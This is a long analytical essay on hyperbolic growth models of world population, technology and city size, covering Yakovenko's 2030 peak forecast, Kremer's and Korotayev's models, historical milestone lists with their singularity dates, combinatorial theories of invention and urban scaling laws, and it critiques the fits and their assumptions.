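The date of 2030 also depends on the cut-off in Yakovenko's curve, not only on the hyperbola. Without the cut-off, the curve gives 3.5 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion, and 8.5 billion for 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. Errors of this size look small on a plot of 1/N that starts in 1700. The cut-off has to lower the curve long before 2000, and Yakovenko explains that it forces the date to be as early as 2030.

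In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza applied the cut-off to the yearly increase in population instead of to population itself. In his model the increase peaks at t_s and the total levels off at twice the population of that year. He first put t_s at 2007 and later at 2000, which would mean a final population of about 12 billion. Yakovenko rejects this because the date doesn't match his own 2030. But the yearly increase peaked around 1990 while the total kept rising, which is closer to Kapitza's picture than to a collapse after 2030.

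### The next peak

In Yakovenko's formula, the population falls after 2030 as fast as it rose, because the formula is symmetric about t_s. It drops to 5.82 billion by 2062. No data support this half of the curve, and the decline is hard to believe. Losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year. Just over 60 million people die each year now, so at that rate the population would shrink more slowly even if nobody had another child.

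The early part of Yakovenko's forecast already appears too low. His curve matches the latest count in the World Bank series he used, 8.062 billion for 2023. The world has since added about 70 million people a year, which would bring the total to roughly 8.27 billion in mid-2026. His curve gives 8.18 billion for that date and never goes above 8.23 billion. For the population to peak in 2030, births would have to halve or deaths double within four years.

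The UN expects the peak much later, at about 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo, followed by a slow decline to around 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). Its demographers take the number of people of each age in each country and apply expected birth, death and migration rates year by year, rather than fitting a curve to the total. Unlike a formula for N, this method takes into account that most of the parents of the next 20 years are already alive. Because so many of them are young, the population keeps growing for decades after the average family falls to about two children. Yakovenko opens with a news report that world fertility may already have dropped below replacement level and treats it as a sign of imminent decline, but a decline doesn't quickly follow such a drop.

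The UN's forecasts can also be wrong. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been lowering them and moving the peak closer, and he expects this to continue. In 2017 it projected 11.2 billion people for 2100, a billion more than it does now. He also says his date is roughly compatible with the UN's low scenario, which assumes half a child fewer per woman than the main one. But even in that scenario, the population peaks only around the middle of the century, at close to 9 billion.

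Yakovenko allows for a delay of "a decade or two", which he considers tiny on the scale of human history. That would make his peak date hard to refute before 2050. His maximum population of 8.23 billion will be easier to check, since the UN projects about 8.6 billion people for 2030.

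## Why would population and technology speed each other up?

Economists later explained hyperbolic population growth more specifically than von Foerster, who attributed it to cooperation. In their account, more people produce more ideas, and when people live near subsistence, those ideas allow the world to feed a larger population.

The first link comes from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Two farmers can't use the same ox at the same time, but every farmer can use crop rotation at once, and inventing it takes the same effort whether ten people adopt it or ten million. The second link comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. The economist Michael Kremer combined the two links in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and derived hyperbolic growth from them.

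### Kremer's derivation

The model has N people and a level of technology A.

1. People produce output Y = A·N^α on a fixed amount of land, with α between 0 and 1. Extra workers add less and less, and income per person is A·N^(α−1).
2. Population adjusts at once to keep income per person at a constant level, w. Above w people have more surviving children, and below it they have fewer. Setting A·N^(α−1) = w gives N = (A/w)^(1/(1−α)), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
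3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and every idea eventually spreads to everyone. Each invention raises technology by a percentage, not a fixed amount. The growth rate of technology is then g·N, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together gives the growth rate of population:

(dN/dt)/N = [g/(1−α)]·N

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

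The third step is the most doubtful. In 1992 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, dA/dt = g·N^γ·A^θ, in which γ measures how much extra people add to research and θ how much existing knowledge helps it. Both are 1 in the simple model. With Jones's equation, the scale exponent becomes:

B = γ − (1−α)(1−θ)

Suppose existing knowledge doesn't help research at all (θ = 0), with γ = 1 and α = 2/3. B is then 2/3, which still produces a singularity. Each new idea is a smaller percentage improvement than the last, but it still makes it possible to feed more people, who then have more ideas.

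### A million years of population estimates

If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, the population growth rate would not depend on population size. Kremer tested this with 37 growth rates, from a million years ago, when the estimated population was 125,000, to the 1980s. He found that annual growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03). The intercept was almost exactly zero, as the model predicts.

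The 1960 formula implies nearly the same figure, about 0.53 points per billion in 1960. Kremer's coefficient, applied to the 3.02 billion people alive that year, puts the singularity in 2023. The agreement is weak confirmation because both studies describe the same history and use many similar estimates.

Three other sets of population estimates gave values between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the data would bias the analysis against the result, because an undercount at one date makes a small population appear to grow quickly afterwards.

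The fit is much worse for early farming, however. If the growth rate rises by half a percentage point per billion people, the population of 7 million in 4000 BC should have grown by about 0.004% a year. In Kremer's table, that population doubled over the next thousand years, which is 0.07% a year. An error this size barely affects the regression because both rates are tiny compared with the 2% of the 1960s.

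Roodman also objects that the regression treats the errors in different periods as independent, although a plague that kills a third of Europe also reduces the number of inventors in later centuries. The method may therefore understate how far history could have strayed from the curve. Kremer's estimates of B range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped in 1960. Later researchers have also challenged the early population figures.

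### Regions cut off by the sea

The end of the last ice age allows a different kind of test. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed technology faster.

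Kremer compared them as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact. The last column gives the densities from his model, which he set to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
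| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

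Those odds overstate the evidence, because land area can matter for other reasons. The geographer Jared Diamond later argued that Eurasia's lead came largely from its many wild plants and animals suitable for farming. A larger continent is likely to have more such species, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect.

The model predicts the ranking of population densities better than the densities themselves. Its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. It also requires population growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the regression estimate. Kremer suggests that the population of 10,000 BC may have been larger than he assumed, and that sub-Saharan Africa was partly isolated from the rest of the Old World. With both changes, the predicted American density rises to about 0.2.

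### Lee's model and Korotayev's world system

A feedback between people and ideas doesn't have to end in a singularity. In 1988 the economist Ronald Lee combined Malthus's link with Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces people to adopt better farming methods. His model has the same loop as Kremer's but makes growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology instead of their levels.

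In Kremer's model, a population increase from 10 million to 100 million multiplies the growth rate of technology by ten. In Lee's model, the same increase adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, and an increase from 100 million to a billion adds that amount again. Lee's model therefore produces double-exponential growth, which has no singularity. Roodman calls Lee's functional form unusual. Kremer's has the clearer justification, since ten times as many equally inventive people should have ten times as many ideas.

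The historian Andrey Korotayev kept the singularity but dropped the assumption that population adjusts at once. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, uses two equations:

dN/dt = a(bK − N)N and dK/dt = cNK

K is the level of technology, and bK is the number of people the Earth can support with it. In the first equation, population follows a logistic curve with bK as its limit, and in the second, that limit rises faster as population grows. The model accounts for 99.8% of the variation in world population between 1650 and 1962, and for 96% when the simulation starts in 25,000 BC.

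Such percentages are less impressive than they look, because almost any two steeply rising curves agree closely. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted two curves to world output from year 1 to 1973. One becomes infinite in 1987 and explains 99.6% of the variation, while the other becomes infinite in 2005 and explains 99.9%.

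For 10,000–500 BC, the constant c has to be six to eight times as large as for later periods, or about 3 points of growth per billion people. That is close to the value required for the isolated regions, whose calculations also start in 10,000 BC. Early farmers therefore multiplied much faster than the later relationship implies. Korotayev takes this as a sign that the world system changed radically in the first millennium BC.

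Korotayev's "world system" answers the objection that the combined population of places like Tasmania and China shouldn't matter if their people couldn't share ideas. He agrees that four sealed-off populations would not invent faster than one. But he argues that by the first century AD, more than 90% of humanity lived in a connected belt from the Atlantic to the Pacific, across which ironworking had spread within a few centuries. This is a good reply for the past 2,500 years but a weaker one for earlier periods. He also argues partly in a circle when he treats the hyperbolic trend itself as evidence that the system existed.

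Korotayev and Malkov extend the theory to output. If each person's income above subsistence rises in proportion to population, total surplus income rises with the square of population, which would explain why output followed a steeper hyperbola than population did. The theory implies the same singularity date for both, but their best fits give 2014 for population and 2005 for output.

### Why the loop broke

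Population can keep pace with technology only while births can rise fast enough. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth is negative for the very poor, rises with income to a maximum, and then declines. As technology speeds up, population lags slightly behind and income rises slowly. Eventually, population would have to grow faster than its maximum rate to keep pace. Income then rises faster, and once it passes the level at which population growth peaks, population growth falls.

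A rough calculation shows when population growth might fall behind technology. At 0.52 percentage points per billion people, keeping up requires growth above the actual peak of about 2% a year once the population passes about 3.8 billion. It did so in the early 1970s, roughly a decade after growth peaked. This is not a successful forecast, because the 2% comes from the historical record and Kremer's theory doesn't say what the maximum should be.

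*Models of the World human population growth*, a 2009 review, describes a similar change to Korotayev's equations, in which an added negative feedback makes population growth level off while surplus income per person can still grow at an unlimited rate. *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* describes the pattern since the early 1970s as closer to a logistic curve. The cause differs, though, because logistic growth slows when resources run short, whereas population growth slowed as people became richer.

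In the demographic transition, death rates fell before birth rates, so population growth accelerated at first. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020.

Economists disagree about why birth rates fell. Kremer points to income and to several theories of why richer parents have fewer children. One is that parents with higher wages give up more income for each hour they spend raising children. Oded Galor argues that the main cause was technology, which increased the demand for educated workers and so led parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. He doubts that income was the trigger, because birth rates fell at about the same time in Western European countries with very different incomes. In both accounts, technological progress, which had earlier increased the population, began to reduce birth rates.

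In Jones's equation, if θ is below 1 and population grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at γn/(1−θ). With γ = 1.2 and θ = 0.4, population growth of 1% a year gives technology growth of 2% a year. Under Malthusian conditions, with α = 2/3, the same values give B = 1. The equation can therefore produce hyperbolic growth before the transition and exponential growth after it.

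It doesn't easily explain the United States, where, as Roodman notes, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Jones's explanation is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population because a rising share of people went into research, a trend that can't continue indefinitely.

### A shrinking population

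In Kremer's model, population eventually approaches zero if its growth rate stays negative at high incomes. Technology stops improving but doesn't decline. Suppose θ = γ = 1, technology is growing at 1% a year, and population starts to shrink by 1% a year. The growth rate of technology then falls with the number of inventors, and technology levels off at 2.7 times its starting value. With θ = 0.4 and γ = 1.2, it levels off at about twice its starting value.

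Jones reached a similar result in 2022, which he called the "Empty Planet", where living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. In Kremer's version, income per person would still rise by about 0.3% a year because each remaining person has more land, but total output would fall towards zero.

Small populations can also lose knowledge. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. Kremer thinks such losses matter little for the world as a whole.

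Technological progress could slow even before population falls. Lanz, Dietz and Swanson (2017), in *Global population growth, technology and Malthusian constraints*, fitted a model of population, farming and research to data from 1960–2010 and projected slower progress afterwards. Moving a larger share of people into research would postpone the slowdown, and AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of researchers.

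### Do more people really mean more ideas?

One objection is that China and India had huge populations but were poor and produced few inventions for much of the modern era. Kremer replies that countries borrow ideas, so Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it. Poverty may also make people less inventive, but with α = 2/3, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. These replies are reasonable, but they mean that comparing countries in contact with each other can't test the theory.

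Comparisons over time are also difficult. In Lee's model, a larger population first lowers incomes, perhaps for several centuries, before the extra ideas outweigh the crowding. The benefit would be hard to detect even in population swings lasting 500 years.

Kremer argues against the possibility that technology accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next easier, and population merely followed. To match the record without any contribution from population, θ would have to be about 4, so every doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything like that much. The argument would not hold if θ was once near 4 and later fell below 1, though Kremer considers this implausible.

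Institutions are a stronger rival explanation. In Jones's simulation of growth since 25,000 BC, the yearly number of new ideas rose about 110,000-fold by the twentieth century. Larger population accounted for a factor of 108, existing knowledge for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors, including property rights, for a factor of 245. Kremer expects differences in institutions to average out over very long periods. But if institutions improve steadily, their effects don't average out, and a regression on population alone attributes some of them to population.

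## Do inventions and historical milestones come ever closer together?

In Kremer's model, inventions come faster as the population grows. Some researchers have looked for this acceleration in history by listing major turning points, from the origin of life (or of the galaxy) to the present, and measuring the gaps between them. On the best-known lists, the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades, and a hyperbola fitted to the lists becomes infinite in the late 2020s. But people chose the events, and a list that covers recent times in more detail than remote ones produces the same curve.

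### From a list of events to a date

A milestone's rate is the inverse of the number of years until the next one. If the Industrial Revolution (about 1775) came 125 years before modern physics, radio and the car (about 1900), the rate for 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. Researchers plot these rates against time and fit a curve:

rate = C/(t_c − t)

In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis published a list of 28 "canonical milestones", most of them clusters of events, which he drew from thirteen sources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the list, leaving out the Big Bang, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" in 2003. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work.

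| Event | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million years ago | 590–510 million years ago |
| End of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million years ago | 66 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | 2.0–1.6 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Latest entry | Internet, human genome (about 1995) | Collapse of the communist bloc (1991) |

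Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the curve to both lists:

- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Because C is close to 2, the wait for the next milestone is about half the time left before the singularity. This gives roughly one milestone per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. Each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate. When Korotayev also let the exponent of (t_c − t) vary, the fits gave 1.003 and 1.01. An exponential, which is how Kurzweil described the pattern, fits these points badly.

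The shape of the curve is much better determined than the date. In Korotayev's fit to Modis's list, every milestone implies its own singularity date, which is its year plus 2.054 times the gap that follows it:

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next | Implied singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 437 BC | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome, invention of zero | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
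| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, radio | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| Transistor, structure of DNA | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

Only the last three gaps point to the early twenty-first century, and they are 39 years apart. The billions of years before them help fix C but barely constrain the date.

Other fits to the same lists therefore give quite different dates. Panov put the singularity of his own list in 2004, while Bellina and colleagues put it in 2016. Their date for Modis's list, the 2057 mentioned earlier, has a margin of 18 years and is based on a mistake. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, but they counted them back from 2020, which puts the arrival of the internet in 2015. Counting from 2000, their calculation gives about 2038.

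### Would any list look like this?

Dates scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the present would give a hyperbola. As many events would fall between 1,000 and 100 years ago as between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, so the gaps would be proportional to distance from the present, and the curve would become infinite at about the time the list was drawn up. Dates scattered evenly over the past four billion years would not give a hyperbola, because the gaps would be about as long at the end as at the beginning.

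By a rough calculation, a straight line on log-log axes would account for about 97% of the variation in 27 dates placed at random on that scale. For the real lists the figure is 99.9%, so their events are spaced more regularly than chance would produce. We would expect this if a compiler merged neighbouring events into single milestones, as Modis did.

History may have accelerated in this way, or it may only seem to have done so because recent events left better records and their consequences are still familiar. Modis's list has separate entries for 1900, 1950 and 1995, but a single entry for the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. A historian a thousand years from now might well merge radio, the transistor and the internet into one entry.

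In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that one of Kurzweil's milestone charts stopped about 30 years before his book appeared. Drum extended the chart's straight line to the present and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that a similar chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800.

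Kelly's claim is a little too strong. A forecaster in 1800 who used the gap from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, with the same value of C, would have forecast 2106. But 2106 and 1800 would be indistinguishable on a chart that spans billions of years.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so it can't run into the future. He said he had meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but the same relationship drawn on an ordinary time axis is Korotayev's hyperbola, which does run a short way into the future before reaching its singularity. Kurzweil's own singularity date of 2045 doesn't depend on the milestones. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it comes largely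 from extrapolating the price of computer hardware.

Biologists have a related problem with rates of evolution, which look faster over short periods than over long ones. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that measurement error accounts for most of this. The error in a measured change doesn't depend on how much time has passed, so dividing it by time produces a hyperbola.

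One test of the idea was to shuffle the amounts of change at random among the time intervals. In the largest data set tested, with 5,886 observations, a model explained 86.9% of the variation when fitted to the real data and 85.6% when fitted to shuffled data. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* points to the same difficulty with having the interval in the denominator.

A milestone rate is an extreme case, since its numerator is always one event. The analogy isn't exact, because milestone charts plot the rate against the date rather than the gap. The hyperbola therefore appears only if the gaps shrink towards the present, which again depends on who chose the events.

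Korotayev's main reply is that the two lists are independent. He found no shared sources in their references, and Panov had relied mostly on Russian scholarship. The lists barely match between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev himself had "serious doubts" about the choice and dating of the milestones, and took them seriously only when both lists gave nearly the same equation.

This is good evidence that neither man copied the other or invented the pattern, but much weaker evidence against a bias towards recent events. Both men worked around the year 2000 and would have shared that bias whatever they read. Lists from other periods would be a better test. Korotayev mentions one early attempt, by the historian Henry Adams in 1909. One of Adams's calculations gave a singularity in 1921, twelve years ahead, as the bias would predict. The other gave 2025, which supports the defenders'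 view.

Korotayev also connects the milestones with population, using calculations by Alexey Fomin. Fomin found that population grew 2.5- to 2.8-fold between successive revolutions in the human part of Panov's list. The gaps between revolutions in Panov's list shrank by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The milestone rate would then be proportional to population, as Kremer's theory implies.

But this match adds little to the separate fits, because a population that follows a hyperbola with the same singularity date must grow 2.7-fold whenever the time left before that date shrinks by a factor of 2.7. The number of human inventors also cannot explain the milestones from the billions of years before there were any inventors.

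### The milestones that didn't arrive

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil, using the same list. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and measured the complexity that each one added as the inverse of the gap after it. He then fitted two curves, with the milestone's number on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compares their forecasts:

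| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit has a singularity because its horizontal axis counts milestones, not years. Each milestone multiplies the rate by about 2.1, so the gaps between milestones shrink like the doubling times of a hyperbola. The fit therefore implies infinitely many milestones by about 2021. Modis says that none of the five milestones in the table has appeared, since nothing after the internet compares with DNA or nuclear energy.

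Korotayev's later date doesn't escape this test. Starting from 1995, his formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and August 2026.

Whether the milestones failed to arrive is partly a matter of opinion, because no rule determines what counts as one. Someone who wanted to fill the gaps could count the breakthrough in neural networks in 2012 and the first mRNA vaccines in 2020. Modis suggests that his 2033 milestone may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and bioengineering, and much of that work is already under way. The missing milestones are therefore weaker evidence than they appear in the table.

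His logistic curve and the exponential describe the old data about equally well, except at the most recent point. After 1950 the exponential implies a gap of about 29 years, but the gap on the list is 45 years, so most of the logistic curve's advantage comes from a single gap. The logistic curve also puts the peak of complexity almost exactly at the last milestone on the list, with 50.1% of the total growth complete, and data from the first half of an S-curve constrain the second half poorly.

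Modis supports the logistic curve with an argument from physics. When cream mixes into coffee, the cup is simple to describe at the start, complicated in the middle and simple again at the end, and he expects the world's complexity to rise and fall in the same way. A closed system behaves that way, but the Earth receives energy from the sun, and Modis himself treats the milestone record as an open system.

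Most defenders of the hyperbola don't expect it to continue either. Korotayev thinks the singularity date marks a turning point after which change slows, and he dates the start of the slowdown in population and economic growth to about 1973. LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, says no real trend will last until its singularity. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a book of theirs in which some contributors expect a technological singularity, others a levelling off, and others no pattern at all.

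This is the "change of regime" reading again. It fits the missing milestones, but both a slowdown decades before 2029 and an upheaval in 2029 would count in its favour. LePoire himself asks whether a hypothesis about such ill-defined events can be disproved at all.

### Why combining old things could give a hyperbola

Bellina and colleagues try to explain the curve as well as fit it. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of new things one step away from what already exists. New things come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations rises very quickly.

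1. Suppose M elements exist. Three elements can form three singles, three pairs and one triple, or seven combinations, and M elements can form 2^M − 1.
2. Larger combinations succeed less often. If each extra ingredient multiplies the chance of success by α, a number between 0 and 1, the successes add up to (1 + α)^M − 1. For three elements and α = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 2.375.
3. For large M the −1 doesn't matter, and the number of elements grows as dM/dt = ν·e^(βM), where β = ln(1 + α) and ν sets the time scale. Each new element therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α.
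4. Call the rate ρ. Its relative growth rate is β times the speed at which M grows, which is ρ itself, so dρ/dt = βρ². This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, and its solution is ρ = 1/[β(t_c − t)].

The rate of milestones follows a hyperbola, but their total number grows only logarithmically as the time left before the singularity shrinks. By Korotayev's fit to Modis's list, about 14 milestones would occur between 1995 and one day before the singularity.

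The fits give α = 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's. In step 3, α = 0.67 means that each milestone raises the rate by 67%. But the gaps in Modis's list fall from 6 billion years to 45 years in 25 steps, so on average the rate more than doubles with each step.

Bellina and colleagues say that the continuous equation is inaccurate when gaps are long. But their step-by-step recursion, described earlier, raises the rate by only 51% per milestone, which is partly why it puts the next milestone as late as 2045. At the list's average pace, the milestone after 1995 would have come in about 2016.

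Combination is a plausible mechanism for tools, since a car combines an engine with wheels. It is less clear what combining the Cambrian explosion with the fall of Rome would mean. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they allow every combination.

Population needs another version because its hyperbola describes the number of people, not the rate at which people are added. Bellina and colleagues keep only pairs, of which there are N(N − 1)/2, or about N²/2 in a large population. Population then grows at a rate proportional to N², as in the 1960 formula. They criticise earlier work, including Korotayev's, for treating the two hyperbolas as products of one process. Korotayev distinguishes the two equations, but he thinks they describe two sides of a single process.

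Bellina and colleagues justify the N² term, which counts pairs of people, by saying that reproduction involves two people. This doesn't work, because the number of couples rises in proportion to N. Doubling the population doubles the number of possible partners, but it doesn't double the births per person. The N² term has to come from a mechanism such as Kremer's shared inventions. The fitted equation also implies that the population should now be growing by about 120 million a year, which Bellina and colleagues describe as in line with the actual figure of about 75 million.

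### Patents

Counting patents avoids the need to choose milestones, because a government office records every patent. The US Patent Office also labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues used these codes to treat every US patent from 1790 to 2010 as a combination of technologies.

In the data that Bellina and colleagues use, the number of patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and has since grown exponentially. The number of different codes rose only in a straight line until 1980. They therefore apply the combinatorial equation with codes in place of time:

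dP/dC = e^(βC)

Here P is the number of patents and C the number of codes. Patents grow exponentially with codes. If codes grow steadily, patents grow exponentially with time and never reach a singularity. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and the equation implies about 821 new patents for each additional code.

The model assumes rather than explains the steady growth of codes that rules out a singularity. Its parameters also differ enormously between milestones and patents. Each milestone raises the rate of new milestones by 67%, whereas each code raises the number of patents per new code by about 0.004%. The same form of equation describes both, but this is little reason to think that they share a mechanism.

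Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, ask instead what happens when old ideas go out of use. In their model, each invention combines k earlier ones, and an invention becomes less likely to be used as newer ones accumulate. If its usefulness falls as a power γ of the number of inventions made since, the total number N grows as:

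dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)k)

The scale exponent is therefore B = (1 − γ)k − 1, and a singularity occurs only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). When inventions combine in pairs (k = 2), γ must be below 0.5 for a singularity to occur. At exactly 0.5, growth is exponential, so the patent record would fit this model only if combination and ageing happened to balance.

If usefulness instead falls exponentially, there is no singularity for any k. The stock of usable ideas stops growing because old ones drop out as fast as new ones arrive, and inventions eventually come at a constant rate. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole". In their example, an invention's chance of being used halves after about 350,000 later inventions.

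While the total is well below that number, almost no inventions have aged, and a hyperbolic fit would give a singularity date. Solé and colleagues don't estimate γ from the patent record, so they leave open how fast real inventions age.

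## Does the growth of cities lead to a singularity?

In Kremer's theory, a larger population produces more ideas in total but no more per person. Large cities seem to produce more ideas per person, since their residents earn more and patent more per person than those of small cities. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) turned this pattern into a growth equation in which a city's population reaches infinity in finite time unless major innovations keep interrupting its growth.

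### Wages, patents and roads

The team, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, compared hundreds of cities using the formula Y = Y0·N^b, where N is a city's population, Y is a total such as wages or patents, and Y0 is a constant. If the exponent b is 1, Y is proportional to population. The last column below follows from the exponents.

| Quantity | b | 95% range | Change per person when population doubles |
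|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | +12% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | +9% |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | none |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | −15% |

Infrastructure grows more slowly than population because more people share each road or cable. To explain why wages, patents and crime grow faster than population, Bettencourt and colleagues point to contacts between people. If everyone in a city dealt with everyone else, the number of contacts would be N(N − 1)/2, and b would be close to 2. Limited time and attention prevent that. They suppose that people in the largest city have 10 to 100 times as many productive contacts as people in a town ten million times smaller, which gives a b between 1.14 and 1.29. The factor of 10 to 100 is a guess,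 so the match with the data shows only that the explanation is possible.

Other researchers have found similar exponents. *How the geometry of cities determines urban scaling laws* gives typical ranges of 1.1 to 1.2 for output, patents and crime, and 0.8 to 0.9 for infrastructure.

### The growth equation

Suppose it costs R a year to maintain each resident and E to add a new one. Income pays for maintenance first, and whatever remains pays for growth:

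Y0·N^b = R·N + E·dN/dt

Rearranged, this is:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^b − (R/E)·N

The first term alone gives the hyperbolic growth equation with B = b − 1, and the second is a steady loss. Solving the full equation takes three steps.

1. Let u = N^(1−b). The equation becomes du/dt = (1 − b)·[Y0/E − (R/E)·u], which contains no powers of u.
2. The value u = Y0/R never changes. There income exactly covers maintenance, and the population is N* = (Y0/R)^(1/(1−b)).
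3. The gap between u and Y0/R changes exponentially, at the rate (b − 1)·R/E.

If b is below 1, the gap closes and the population levels off at N*. If b equals 1, the substitution doesn't work, but the original equation already gives exponential growth at a rate of (Y0 − R)/E.

If b is above 1, the gap widens. A city that starts above N* has a u below Y0/R, and u falls until it reaches zero, when N is infinite. This happens at:

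t_c = −E/[(b − 1)·R] · ln[1 − (R/Y0)·N0^(1−b)]

A city that starts below N* can't cover its maintenance and dwindles towards nothing. (The main text of the 2007 paper prints this condition the wrong way round, but its supporting information has it right.)

Suppose a city of one million people has an income 1.4 times its maintenance costs. Bettencourt and colleagues interpret E/R as the time a person needs to become productive, about 20 years. With that value, the city initially grows by 0.4/20, or 2% a year. The table gives its population in millions for three values of b.

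| Year | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 150 | 3.9 | 20 | 373 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 55 | 112,000 |
| Later | levels off at 5.4 | grows for ever | infinite at year 251 |

With b = 1.1, the break-even population N* is about 35,000. If every city had the same constants, every smaller town would be dying out. But many small towns survive and grow, so the constants must differ from place to place, and the equation doesn't explain why.

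Bettencourt and colleagues give a much shorter time, about 50 years for a city of one million. This figure requires b to be about 1.1 and Y0 to equal R. The city's income would then be four times its maintenance costs, and the city would already be growing by about 15% a year, which very few cities of that size have done. With b = 1.2 and the same other assumptions, the singularity would be less than seven years away.

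The equation also assumes that a city uses all its resources beyond maintenance to add people. But residents of rich cities mostly spend higher incomes on themselves, the same change that broke Kremer's loop between technology and population. Cities also grow largely by attracting people from elsewhere, which can't continue without limit.

### Innovations that must come ever faster

Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a growing city will run short of resources before its population becomes infinite, so that income no longer covers maintenance and the city collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants in the growth equation, which starts a new cycle from a larger population. For large cities t_c is roughly proportional to N^(1−b), so they conclude that innovations must come at ever shorter intervals.

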